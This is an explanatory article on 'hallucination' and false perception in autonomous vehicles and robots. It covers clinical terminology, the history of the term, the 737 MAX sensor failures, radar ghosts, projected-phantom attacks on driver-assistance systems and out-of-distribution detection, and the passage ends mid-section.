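# Hallucination in autonomous AI systems, and how it differs from false perception at the sensor

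## What does "hallucination" mean for a person and for a machine?

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception that occurs without an external stimulus but has the force of a real perception. In artificial intelligence, the word usually refers to false content that a system presents in the same form as its true content, such as a chatbot's invented citation. In autonomous systems, which act on their surroundings with little human direction, a hallucination can have physical effects. For example, a self-driving car's software may report a pedestrian on an empty road, which may cause the car to brake.

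Machines misperceived their surroundings long before anyone called it hallucination, and engineers have other explanations for such errors. Dirt on a lens, a laser pulse that bounces off a shop window or a life-size figure on the back of a van can each make a car detect a person where there is none. Some writers would call all of these errors hallucinations, while others reserve the word for content that a learned model adds even though the sensor data were sound. *False perception* is a neutral term that can be used for all of these cases before anyone has established the cause. It means any state of the surroundings that a system reports or acts on but that does not match the actual surroundings.

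### Hallucination and its neighbours in the clinic

The clinical definition has two conditions: nothing outside the person corresponds to what they see or hear, and the experience has the compelling reality of ordinary perception. The Oxford English Dictionary's definition, quoted by the language blog Grammarphobia (2023), includes only the first condition. It describes the apparent perception of "an external object when no such object is actually present".

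Clinicians call a distorted perception of a real stimulus an illusion, as when a coat on a door looks like a man in the dark. Phantosmia, smelling an odour that is not there, is a hallucination, whereas parosmia, smelling a real odour as something else, is an illusion. If there is no stimulus but the person recognises the experience as unreal, the usual term is pseudohallucination. Mental imagery differs from these because the person calls it up at will and does not confuse it with sight.

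The borders between these terms vary by source. Clinicians distinguish hallucination from illusion by the stimulus, while the dictionary entry quoted by Grammarphobia distinguishes them by belief and says that a hallucination does not necessarily involve a false one. Someone who sees a cat on the bed but knows there is no cat is therefore hallucinating by the dictionary definition, but perhaps only pseudohallucinating by the clinical one. In the earliest English example, the seventeenth-century physician Thomas Browne wrote of vision that is "depraved" and receives "its objects erroneously", which is closer to what a clinician would now call an illusion.

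Whether tinnitus counts as a hallucination can depend on its cause. Many cases count as simple hallucinations of sound. But some people with a pulsing form of tinnitus are hearing blood move through vessels near the ear, and because that sound exists, they are not hallucinating. Two patients could therefore describe the same noise in the same words when only one of them is hallucinating.

Confabulation is a false account that fills a gap in memory or knowledge, given without intent to deceive. The mental-health site Integrative Psych (2025) describes it as unintentional fabrication or misremembering, and argues that the term suits the errors of language models better than "hallucination" does, because a language model does not perceive anything. That argument applies less well to a car, which has sensors.

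Applying the clinical terms to a car does not require assuming that it has experiences. The criterion of a missing stimulus applies directly, because an investigator can check whether there was a person on the road. The nearest software counterpart to "the force of a real perception" is that the false entry has the same format as a true one, and perhaps the same confidence score, so everything downstream treats the two alike. On that reading, an entry that the software flags as doubtful resembles a pseudohallucination.

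### A car approaches a crossing

Suppose the car is approaching a pedestrian crossing at 50 kilometres an hour. It has a camera and a lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their echoes. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, so something reflected it 30 metres away. The *sensor record* is the raw data from the sensors, before any learned model has interpreted it. Here it is a grid of brightness values from the camera and a cloud of distance points from the lidar, none of them labelled "pedestrian".

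Learned perception attaches these labels, usually with one or more neural networks that engineers have trained on labelled examples. The network identifies possible objects and gives each a class, a position and a confidence score, and the software discards those that score below a threshold. The remaining objects make up the *perception output*, a description of the surroundings, often in the form of a list. In this case the list has one entry, a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right of the lane, walking left at 1.4 metres a second.

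The *planner*, the part of the system that chooses actions, works from this list and typically has no access to the pixels. The car will reach the crossing in a little over two seconds. By then the pedestrian will have covered about three metres and will be standing in the lane. Stopping within 30 metres takes a steady deceleration of about 3.2 metres per second squared, so the planner selects a stop, and the control software turns it into brake pressure. (Some developers train a single network to go from the sensor record straight to steering and braking. Such a car may have no readable list at all, which makes a false perception harder to locate.)

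The list can be wrong in two basic ways. It can include a pedestrian when the crossing is empty, which is a *spurious detection*, or false positive. It can also omit someone who is crossing, which is a *missed detection*, or false negative. Both terms describe a mismatch between the list and the street, whatever the cause. Raising the confidence threshold removes some spurious detections but causes more missed ones. The consequences are unequal, since a car that brakes for nobody may be hit from behind, while a car that fails to brake may kill someone.

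This way of scoring errors obscures the clinical distinction between hallucination and illusion. Suppose the network reports the pedestrian as a road sign. This resembles an illusion, because the system misread a real stimulus. But the usual scoring rule accepts a detection only if both its position and its class match a real object, so the mistake is counted twice, as a false sign and as a missed pedestrian. Someone who sees only the counts cannot distinguish this mistake from two unrelated ones, in which the system reported a sign where there was no object and also missed a pedestrian.

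### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably rely on a system, has a vocabulary for tracing a bad outcome to its origin. Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr set it out in a 2004 taxonomy. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the proven or presumed cause of an error.

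At the crossing, the failure might be hard braking on a clear road. The error is the entry for a pedestrian who does not exist. The fault could be a lidar knocked out of alignment or a gap in the training data that left the network poor at interpreting shadows. Avizienis and colleagues count design mistakes and hostile inputs as faults, along with broken parts, so "fault" is much broader than *sensor fault*, which means only a damaged, miscalibrated or failing sensor that delivers wrong data.

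A fault can lie dormant for years without causing an error, as the gap in the training data will until the right shadow falls. An error need not cause a failure either. For example, a phantom pedestrian walking away on the far pavement will not change the plan. The chain from fault to error to failure also repeats at every level of the system. For the perception software, putting a phantom on the list is already a failure, because its function is to produce a correct list. For the planner, the same entry is an external fault, and the planner may be working exactly as designed.

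"Hallucination" has no fixed place in this scheme. A writer may apply the word to the defect in the network (a fault), the phantom entry (an error) or the car's visible behaviour (a failure), and much of the confusion about it comes from switching between these meanings.

### How the word entered machine research

The earliest documented uses of the term already conflict, and one of them is a complaint. In *Automatic summarising of English texts*, a thesis submitted to the University of Cambridge in December 1982, Tait discussed FRUMP, an earlier program that skimmed news stories by matching them against stored expectations about their topics. *Why “Hallucination”?* (Pearson, 2024), a history of the term, quotes Tait's name for one of FRUMP's defects, the "hallucination of matches". The program would find "a text which fits its expectations, regardless of what the input text actually says".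 Tait's second objection, which still holds, was that FRUMP gave no sign that it was in difficulty. He thought it would probably do better to produce no analysis at all.

The other early use of "hallucination" describes a design goal. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, set out to clean up fingerprint images. An examiner or a program matches two prints by their minutiae, mostly the points where a ridge branches or ends. A full print has 50 to 150 minutiae, and about a dozen are enough to establish a match. But sweat pores leave holes in the ridges and stray bridges connect one ridge to another, so a raw image contains far more false minutiae than true ones.

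Mjolsness's remedy built on a network that the physicist John Hopfield had described in 1982. In its simplest form, each unit has a value of +1 or −1 and updates by summing the weighted values of the other units and taking the sign of the result. With suitable weights, the network settles into one of a set of stable states. If the designer can make these stable states clean ridge patterns, a network that starts from a noisy fingerprint should settle into the nearest clean pattern.

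Mjolsness divided the work into two stages. He first wanted a network that would turn random input into plausible, clean, fingerprint-like stripes, and he called this stage hallucination. He would then modify the network so that it turned a real print into a cleaned version of the same print. The order makes sense because a network must be able to produce ridges before it can produce the right ones. The second stage turned out to be the hard one. He got an acceptable match between input and output for idealised one-dimensional slices of a print, but did not achieve a satisfactory network for full two-dimensional images.

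Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade, at Carnegie Mellon University, popularized the word "hallucination" in computer vision. Their technical report *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 1999) and the conference paper of the same name (Baker and Kanade, 2000) dealt with faces in surveillance footage, which are often only a few pixels across. Enlarging a face from 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128 means producing 64 pixels for every one in the input. The small image cannot determine the large one, because many different large images would shrink to the same small one.

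To choose among them, Baker and Kanade looked for the large image *G*₀ that minimises

−ln Pr(*G*ₖ | *G*₀) − ln Pr(*G*₀),

where *G*ₖ is the small image that the camera recorded. The first term penalises any large image that does not average down to the small one. The second penalises any that does not look like a face, and the program learns what a face looks like from examples. For each pixel it compares the coarse features at that spot with those at the same spot in every training face, picks the closest face and copies the fine detail from it. The added sharpness of an eyebrow therefore comes from the eyebrows of other people. The two researchers were open about this: the extra pixels, they wrote, "are, in effect, hallucinated".

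In tests on the faces of 100 people, the method beat a standard interpolation technique almost every time once it had about 5,000 training samples. It made little difference on random images, and it did worse than interpolation on 50 miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes. Those scenes were out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the ones the model was trained on. The program still added facial detail to them, so the step that improved the faces made these pictures worse.

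Baker and Kanade also observed that their method adds no new information, yet a person asked whether they recognised the face would be much more confident after seeing the enlarged version. That is a concern for a surveillance system. They still kept the name "hallucination", and in their 2002 journal article, *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them*, they applied a "hallucination or recogstruction algorithm" to printed text as well as faces.

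Sources disagree about who first used the term. A widely cited survey by Ziwei Ji and colleagues, partly reproduced in the OpenAI community forum post *Hallucination vs Confabulation*, credits Baker and Kanade with its first appearance in computer vision. That cannot be right, because Mjolsness's thesis, which was also about images, is more than a decade older. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence “hallucinates”* traces the term back further, to the modelling of biological neurons in the 1970s. The survey is more reliable in reporting that the word had a positive meaning in computer vision, where researchers took advantage of the effect.

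The negative meaning came mainly from work on text. In the 2000s, machine translation researchers used the word for a type of error their systems made. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post about models that "hallucinate" plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at Google, or working with it, applied the term to neural translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Pearson quotes their worry that even occasional hallucinations could make users lose trust in a system or leave a reader confident in a very wrong translation. In a July 2021 warning about its BlenderBot 2 chatbot, Meta defined hallucinations as "confident statements that are not true". Newspapers adopted this usage after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Cambridge dictionary added it in 2023.

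For a translator, hallucination meant a departure from the source text, but Meta's definition for chatbots makes it a departure from the truth, and there may be no source text.

In the same years, computer vision researchers also began to use the word in a negative sense. In 2015 Saurabh Gupta and Jitendra Malik identified hallucinations among the errors of programs that try to work out from a photograph what people are doing and with which objects. By 2018 the term covered non-existent objects that a detector reported because an attacker had tampered with its input. The term then spread easily to vehicles, whose detectors do the same job on the road. Researchers in face enhancement kept the older sense, so one group in the field used the word for an aim and another used it for a defect.

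Pearson divides this history into two traditions. In image processing, "hallucination" refers to the process and all its results, good or bad, while in work on text it refers only to the bad results. The division is helpful but doesn't quite fit object detection, which is image processing yet uses the word for an error.

### Imagined obstacles as training data

Robotics also uses "hallucination" in a constructive sense, and a more radical one, because the robot drives on the basis of obstacles that do not exist. *Toward Agile Maneuvers in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for teaching a wheeled robot to drive through gaps barely wider than itself. Learning by trial and error there causes many crashes, and good human demonstrations are hard to get because people find the driving difficult too. The method, "learning from hallucination", avoids both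 problems by collecting all the data in an empty space.

A planner normally starts from the obstacles and works out a path. Xiao and colleagues did the reverse. They had a robot make random manoeuvres in open space, then worked out which obstacles would have made each manoeuvre optimal. Many arrangements would, so they chose the most constrained one, which contains all the others. In practice, this means treating every place the robot did not pass through as solid. The software then computes what a lidar would have measured inside this imaginary tunnel, and a small neural network learns to map those readings to the command the robot was executing. The training data came from less than four minutes of simulated driving, and training took under a minute.

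The robot kept hallucinating while it moved. A conventional algorithm drew a rough path to the goal, and the software added imagined walls on either side, slightly more than half the robot's width away, so that the network received input similar to its training data. Two safeguards took account of real obstacles. For every lidar beam, the software used the shorter of the real and imagined distances, so an imagined wall could hide open space but never a real obstacle. The method could therefore add spurious detections but not missed ones. Before each command, a separate check simulated the motion against the *real* scan, slowed the robot if a collision looked likely and rejected unsafe commands.

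In most of the 300 simulated environments, the method was at least as fast as the robot's standard planner. In the harder test, four planners each got ten attempts at a physical obstacle course whose narrowest clearance was about 1.3 times the robot's footprint.

| Planner | Clean runs | Finished with a collision | Not finished | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard planner, default settings | 0 | 0 | 10 | none |
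| Network imitating a human driver | 2 | 5 | 3 | 53.9 s |
| Standard planner, tuned from a human demonstration | 8 | 2 | 0 | 74.1 s |
| Learning from hallucination | 9 | 1 | 0 | 45.8 s |

The difference between nine and eight clean runs out of ten is not meaningful, but the difference in speed is large. The two planners that used human driving also had a demonstration on this course, whereas the hallucinating robot trained without any real obstacles. Xiao and colleagues concede that with more engineering for this course, the conventional methods could have performed as well or better.

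Later, *Agile Robot Navigation through Hallucinated Learning and Sober Deployment* (2020) confined the imagining to training, so that the robot drives on its actual surroundings. *From Agile Ground to Aerial Navigation* (2021) replaced the hand-written rule for placing obstacles with a learned one that also suits flying robots, and *Dyna-LfLH* (2024) added moving obstacles. *Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points for Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2025) explains that if the software adds too many moving obstacles, they tend to close the robot into a safe corridor, and the training data no longer contain any decisions about getting out of the way. It seems that even a deliberate hallucination can be bad, in the sense of being useless for training, though it was never expected to be true.

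A clinician would probably not call any of this hallucination, because the engineers create the walls on purpose and know they are unreal. That makes the walls more like mental imagery. But while the 2020 robot was driving, its network received the imagined walls in the same format as real ones.

### Symptom, cause or mismatch

If the car at the crossing brakes for a pedestrian who is not there, two engineers may both say that it hallucinated but mean different things. One means only the symptom, that there was a phantom on the car's list of objects. Her colleague means the cause, that a network made something up. He will take the word back if the lidar was out of alignment, much as a doctor will stop calling a patient's tinnitus a hallucination on discovering that it is the sound of blood.

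If a hallucination is defined as a mismatch between what the system reports and the facts, the definition has to specify which facts. Suppose the phantom was the reflection of a real woman in a shop window. The perception output would not match the street, but it would match the sensor record quite well, because the record contains the shape of a woman. Translation has the reverse problem, because a sentence the system adds may be true of the world but absent from the source text. The robot's imaginary tunnel differs from its real surroundings at almost every beam, and the robot's designers count that as success.

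The word "hallucination" could name a symptom, a cause, or a mismatch with some reference, which would then need to be specified. The choice determines what evidence is needed to apply the word. An investigator who uses it for a symptom needs only the perception output and a reliable account of the street. Using it for a cause requires the sensor record first, and if the car did not keep one, the investigator may never be able to justify the word.

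## How do sensors report things that are not there?

Even a complete sensor record may not explain why a system reported an object that isn't there, because the false object may already be in the record, like a woman reflected in a shop window. This is a different problem from a false detection in reliable data, where nothing in the record corresponds to the reported object.

Misleading data can come from a sensor fault, such as a misaligned lidar. They can also come from a *sensor artefact*, a misleading signal that a working sensor records because of a physical effect such as reflection. A *deceptive stimulus* is a real pattern, such as a projected figure, that the sensor records accurately but the system misreads.

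### Sensors that deliver wrong data

A dead pixel is about the mildest sensor fault. It gives the same value whatever the light, and one wrong value among millions rarely changes what a network detects. Dropped frames matter more. If the camera freezes for half a second while the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, and the software keeps using the last image, it will place a stationary pedestrian ahead almost seven metres too far away.

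Calibration drift is harder to notice. The software relies on an accurate record of which way each sensor points. If a camera's mount turns by one degree, the software places objects 30 metres away about half a metre to the side of where they really are. In a car that combines a camera with a lidar, the two positions for a single pedestrian may then differ by enough for the software to list that pedestrian twice. The error is in the numbers that convert pixels into positions, so the pixels are still correct and the image looks normal to anyone who checks it.

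### One false reading on the Boeing 737 MAX

The two fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX are the best-documented cases of software acting on a sensor fault. The aircraft has a sensor on each side that measures its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. Boeing had added flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowered the nose at high angles by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. During manual flight with the flaps up, the original version of MCAS acted as soon as the reading from a single sensor passed a threshold. MCAS was a conventional control law and contained no learned model.

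According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, speed and altitude flags appeared on the captain's display of a Lion Air 737 MAX on 26 October 2018. The problem came back, and on 28 October mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, but the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by shaking the control column, ran the whole way to Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose until the crew cut off the electric trim, which moves the stabiliser.

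That crew reported several malfunctions after landing, but did not mention the stick shaker or cutting off the trim. They also could not report that the two sensors disagreed, because the alert for it was not available on the aircraft. The next morning the same aircraft crashed into the sea with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board.

At one point on that last flight, the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one −3. Neither value is absurd on its own. Only comparing them shows that one must be wrong, and MCAS did not compare them. Each time the captain trimmed the nose back up, the false reading was still there, so MCAS could start again five seconds later. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by US accident investigators, counts more than 20 automatic nose-down commands in about the last six minutes.

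The second accident, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. An airliner climbing away from a runway does not fly at such an angle, so even a simple plausibility check might have rejected the reading. Instead, MCAS responded with four nose-down commands, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. Investigators still disagree about why the sensor failed, which matters for deciding who was responsible but does not change the reading MCAS received. The Ethiopian report blamed probable production defects, while the US and French agencies argued that a bird had struck the vane, as AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* describes.

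Besides affecting MCAS, the false angle triggered the stick shaker and alerts that the captain's airspeed and altitude disagreed with the first officer's. Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would cope with an unwanted MCAS command, but it moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a false sensor reading. The simulated failure was easier to handle than the real one because, as the NTSB points out, the pilots in those tests never faced the other alerts.

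The US aviation regulator described the repairs in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020). MCAS now uses both sensors and can activate only once per high-angle event. Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so the safe response is for MCAS to do nothing. Boeing also fixed the disagreement alert, which had worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator. In the vocabulary of Avizienis and colleagues, the miscalibrated sensor and the design that relied on one sensor were both faults, and replacing the sensor would have removed only the first.

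### How a working radar records a ghost

A sensor that is working properly can still record something false. A lidar pulse may bounce off a shop window and hit another object, which the lidar then places behind the glass. Raindrops and spray also return a small part of each pulse, so a lorry on a wet motorway can trail a cloud of points that looks solid. Many lidars record several echoes per pulse, which helps distinguish drops from solid objects, because the weak echo from a drop usually arrives before a stronger one from whatever is behind it. In a camera, light from a low sun or a headlamp can scatter inside the lens and leave bright patches in the image, known as lens flare.

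A car's radar sends out radio waves and measures how long the echo takes, which direction it comes from and how much its frequency has shifted. The frequency shift gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar. The radar calculates distance from the echo time as if the wave had travelled straight to the object and back. This can produce artefacts when the wave bounces off something else on the way, which engineers call *multipath*.

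Suppose a flat metal barrier runs alongside the road, 3 metres to the right of the radar. A car is 30 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right, so its distance is √(30² + 1²), or 30.0 metres. Part of the signal hits the barrier 18 metres ahead, bounces on to the car and returns the same way. Treating the barrier as a mirror gives the length of this path. The car is 2 metres short of the barrier, so its mirror image is 2 metres beyond the barrier, 5 metres to the right of the radar. The bent path to the car is as long as a straight line to the mirror image, √(30² + 5²), or 30.4 metres. The echo also arrives from the direction of the mirror image, so the radar reports a second car there.

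The radar is sound and the echo is real, since it came off a real car, but there is no car at that position. Other paths produce further ghosts. In *RISE* (2025), a study of radar indoors, the researchers considered the same four ghost paths, with a person in place of the car and a wall in place of the barrier. They left out longer paths because the signal fades so quickly. For the car and the barrier, the geometry gives these values:

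| Path of the signal | Range | Direction | What the radar seems to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight out, straight back | 30.0 m | 1.9° right | The real car |
| Out by the barrier, straight back | 30.2 m | 1.9° right | An echo 0.2 m beyond the real one |
| Straight out, back by the barrier | 30.2 m | 9.5° right | A car about 5 m to the right |
| By the barrier both ways | 30.4 m | 9.5° right | A car 5 m to the right |
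| To the car, to the barrier, to the car again and back | 32.0 m | 1.9° right | A car 2 m beyond the real one |

Speed does not distinguish the mirror-image ghost from a real car either. If the radar is closing on the real car at 10 metres a second, it measures 10.0 for the car and 9.9 for the ghost, which is what it would measure for a real car in the ghost's position. Over several scans the ghost keeps pace with the car but drifts right when the car drifts left.

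Position is a better clue, because software that knows where the barrier is can discard an object 2 metres behind it. But if the reflecting surface is the side of a lorry in the next lane, the same geometry can put the ghost in the lorry's lane, just ahead of it, where a real car could easily be.

A radar may not separate the echoes as neatly as the table does. With a bandwidth of 300 megahertz, it can't separate two echoes by range alone if they are less than about half a metre apart, and the echoes in the first four rows all lie within that distance. If it can't separate them by direction either, they interfere. According to *DoGFlow* (2025), which uses radar to help estimate the motion of lidar points, overlapping signals distort the measured range, angle or speed, and points on the same object can have contradictory speeds. Roads, guardrails and nearby vehicles all produce such reflections.

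### How well filters remove ghosts

A reflected path is longer than the direct one, so a real object always appears nearer than its ghosts. *RISE* uses this to locate a person indoors. Its software considers only echoes stronger than a set fraction of the maximum, takes the nearest as the person, and then looks for ghosts at the ranges and directions that the geometry predicts. This works for one person in a room, but on a road with a dozen vehicles, a distant echo may be a ghost of the nearest car or another real car.

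Trackers follow objects from one scan to the next, so they have more information than a single scan provides. *Multipath Extended Target Tracking with Labeled Random Finite Sets* (2026) presents a tracker that models the reflected copies of real objects as well as their direct echoes. In what appears to be a simulated scene, a perfect tracker would have reported a real object 19,400 times.

| Tracker | Correct reports | False reports | Missed objects |
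|---|---|---|---|
| Models multipath | 18,194 | 872 | 1,206 |
| Variant of the same tracker | 17,540 | 3,511 | 1,860 |
| Does not model multipath | 17,391 | 9,129 | 2,009 |

Adding a model of multipath to the tracker cut the false share of its reports from about a third to just under 5 per cent. The number of missed objects also fell, so the improvement did not come from a stricter threshold. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because a simulated scene tends to follow the same reflection model that the tracker uses.

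The researchers also used real recordings from the Radar Ghost dataset, which contains automotive radar data in which people have labelled the multipath echoes. They chose a sequence in which three pedestrians and a cyclist move between the radar and a reflective wall. They had to loosen the tracker's settings because real echoes vary more. They took the average position of each person's direct echoes as that person's true position, so the reference came from the same radar being tested. That is enough to tell ghosts from direct echoes, but not to detect errors in the direct echoes themselves.

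None of this shows how often ghosts appear in ordinary driving. A scene with a reflective wall is good for studying ghosts because it produces many of them, and a motorway with metal barriers will produce more than a country lane. The tracker's 80 per cent probability of detecting a reflected path was chosen as a setting rather than measured in traffic. *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar* (2026), which addresses the problem at the level of the signal, includes a test with three targets that have two ghosts each.

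### Pictures that a car takes for objects

A projected figure differs from a radar ghost because the camera correctly records light coming from the road in the shape of a person. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) distinguishes projections, which change the scene itself, from attacks that change the pixels after the camera has captured them. The fake lane markings in that study look authentic both to human observers and on camera.

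The best-known demonstration is by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*. They define a phantom as a depthless image, projected or shown on a screen, that an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) treats as a real object. They tested a Tesla Model X, which can brake by itself, and the Mobileye 630, which only warns the driver.

On a closed road, the team projected a picture of a pedestrian in front of the Tesla while it drove at 18 miles an hour, and the car braked to 14. In another test, a stop sign appeared for half a second in an advertisement on a roadside screen, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye device gave false notifications in response to phantom road signs.

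Schneier's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* reports that images lasting 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and that an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye. The project page by Nassi and colleagues instead attributes the eighth of a second to the Tesla. Ignoring anything that appears so briefly would be one defence, but a real pedestrian may also step out from behind a van with very little warning. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car that waited an extra 0.42 seconds before reacting would travel almost six metres in that time.

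The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which cannot detect a flat picture on the road. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and treated whatever the camera detected as real, even if no other sensor confirmed it, though Tesla has not confirmed this. Such a policy would be defensible, since missing a pedestrian is the worse error, but it means that adding sensors does not remove phantoms unless the software can use their readings to reject what the camera detects.

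The team's remedy, GhostBusters, uses only the camera. Four small neural networks each examine one property of a detected road sign: its brightness, surface, surroundings or apparent depth as the car moves. A fifth combines their results. A sign with a brick texture, for instance, is probably a projection on a wall. In the tests, GhostBusters caught 99.4 per cent of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs, compared with 97.6 per cent for a single network that performed the whole task.

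Those figures come from road signs that the team filmed at night, with phantoms projected on nine surfaces. The test images came from the same collection as the training images. The figures are therefore weak evidence about daylight or projected pedestrians. Depth should help more in telling projected pedestrians from real ones than in doing the same for signs, because real signs are also flat. More recent work suggests detectors still have the underlying weakness. In *PHANTOM* (2025), images distorted to exploit perspective misled several types of detector, although the driving tests took place in a simulator.

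Mobileye did not accept that there was a flaw, telling the team that its system had seen an image of a street sign and that this was good enough. Mobileye is right if the task is to find things that look like signs, but a driver wants to know which signs apply to the road, and by that standard the output was false. Nassi and colleagues do not call the phantoms a bug either, but they attribute the problem to training, because the detectors had never learned to tell real objects from pictures of them. Although the camera's data are accurate, the learned model contributes to the error in a way that it does not with a radar ghost.

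### Why reporters call it hallucination

The Boston news site Universal Hub reports in *Maybe it's just as well Boston has gone slow on self-driving cars* that Kevin Fu, an engineering professor at Northeastern University, "can make the vehicles hallucinate". Many cameras use a motion sensor to help steady the image. An outside signal can also disturb that sensor, so that the camera corrects for a movement that never happened and passes on a distorted picture. The sensor isn't broken, but while the interference lasts, it has the same effect as a sensor fault.

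The site's joke about robotaxis on LSD explains much of the appeal of the word "hallucination". A reporter or passenger sees a car react to something nobody else can see. They can't tell whether the cause is a radar ghost, a disturbed camera or an object generated by the network, because the sensor record that would distinguish them is stored in the car. The word describes the symptom accurately, but readers may conclude that the car's artificial intelligence made something up.

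By the clinical criterion, most of these cases are closer to illusions than hallucinations, because there was a stimulus. The radar ghost began as an echo from a real car, the projected pedestrian was real light, and the Lion Air sensor measured real airflow but read 21 degrees too high. The Ethiopian sensor may be an exception, because if a bird did knock the vane off, the reading of 74.5 degrees no longer depended on the airflow. That would be close to a perception without a stimulus, although MCAS contained no learned model that could have generated false content.

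## How do detectors report objects that sound sensor data do not contain?

Unlike MCAS, a learned detector can produce false content from sound data. It may report a pedestrian in an accurate image of an empty road, because its output also depends on patterns from its training data.

### How a detector builds its list

Most detectors begin with far more candidate regions than there are objects. Motro and Ghosh (2019) describe the usual procedure in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*. A trained model scores many overlapping regions, called anchors, for how likely each is to contain an object. Where high-scoring regions overlap, the software keeps only the highest-scoring one. Without this step, called non-maximum suppression, the detector would report a single pedestrian several times.

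The same procedure works on lidar points. Motro and Ghosh built a simple vehicle detector that divides the space around each anchor into 12.5-centimetre cubes and records which cubes contain a point. Decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests, turn that pattern into a score. A quick first pass discards 99.8 per cent of the anchors without a vehicle, but also 14 per cent of those with one, so the detector can lose real objects before it applies a final confidence threshold.

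*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes two decisions that detectors of very different designs have in common. They decide whether a region contains an object or only background, which engineers call *objectness*, and which class the object belongs to. A detector reports a false object when it mistakes background for an object in the first decision, and the second decision determines the class it reports.

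Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, can report background as an object. Its first stage passes on the highest-ranked candidate regions however low their scores are, so even an empty street produces some. The second stage calculates a probability for each object class and for background, but the standard software ignores the background probability and compares only the most probable object class with a threshold. If a region scores 0.6 for background and 0.3 for pedestrian, and the threshold is 0.25, the detector adds a pedestrian to the car's list of objects.

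### How a giraffe becomes a horse

A detector can only use the class names its developers gave it. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows an example in which Faster R-CNN, whose training classes included horses but not giraffes, reported a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96.

The way such detectors calculate confidence helps explain the high figure. The network gives each class *c* a raw score *z*, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

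*p*(*c*) = exp(*z*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*j*)),

where the sum runs over all the classes, including background. Raw scores of 5 for horse, 1 for cow and 1 for background would give the horse 148 / (148 + 2.7 + 2.7), or 0.96. Scores of −5, −9 and −9 would give exactly the same result. The 0.96 means that "horse" fits much better than anything else on the list, which is compatible with its fitting badly. Some detectors, including many of the fast YOLO ("You Only Look Once") type, score each class separately. That avoids this particular problem, but ordinary training still does little to constrain the scores for unfamiliar objects.

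One remedy is to test separately whether a detection resembles any known class. PLUM, Lee and colleagues' version of this test, measures how far the network's internal description of the box's contents lies from the average for each known class. It uses the description from an early enough layer, because later layers specialise in the known classes and may discard the features that distinguish an unknown object from a known one, such as a giraffe from a horse.

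To compare such tests, researchers usually set each one to accept 95 per cent of detections on familiar images, then count how many detections on unfamiliar images it accepts. With a detector trained on the driving dataset BDD100K, a test based on confidence alone accepted 79 to 81 per cent of the detections on unfamiliar images, depending on the image collection, while PLUM accepted 14 to 24 per cent. With a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the confidence test accepted 72 to 75 per cent and PLUM accepted 29 to 44 per cent.

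The method also rejects one in 20 detections on familiar images, and these losses may not be spread evenly. When Lee and colleagues applied a single distance threshold to all the driving detections, it rejected nearly 37 per cent of the familiar ones in the worst-affected group. Small boxes, such as those around distant pedestrians, and boxes cut off by the edge of the image were most likely to be rejected. PLUM compares each box only with others of similar size and position, which reduced the highest rejection rate for any group to below 6 per cent.

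The improvement may be smaller than it appears. In one of the four test combinations, PLUM could partly tell familiar from unfamiliar photographs from patches of empty background, so it may have been detecting differences between the photo collections as well as between the objects. It also accepted a zebra that looked like a horse.

Other researchers use a second model or add an extra class. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* uses an image generator to check whether the contents of a box fit the class the detector assigned. In *DriveOSS* (2026), a lidar benchmark, programs must assign every point to one of 19 known classes or mark it as an outlier. *Beyond Proposals* (2026) reports that existing methods often label some overlapping boxes on the same object as known and others as unknown, and that a small shift near the object's edge can reverse the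 label.

### Training a detector to report less

Wu and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean confident but irrelevant predictions on out-of-distribution inputs. They assembled two test sets of 1,000 images each, intended to contain no object from the detector's training classes, so that every detection would be an error. The "near" set shows things that resemble the training classes, while the "far" set shows very different things or backgrounds with no recognisable object.

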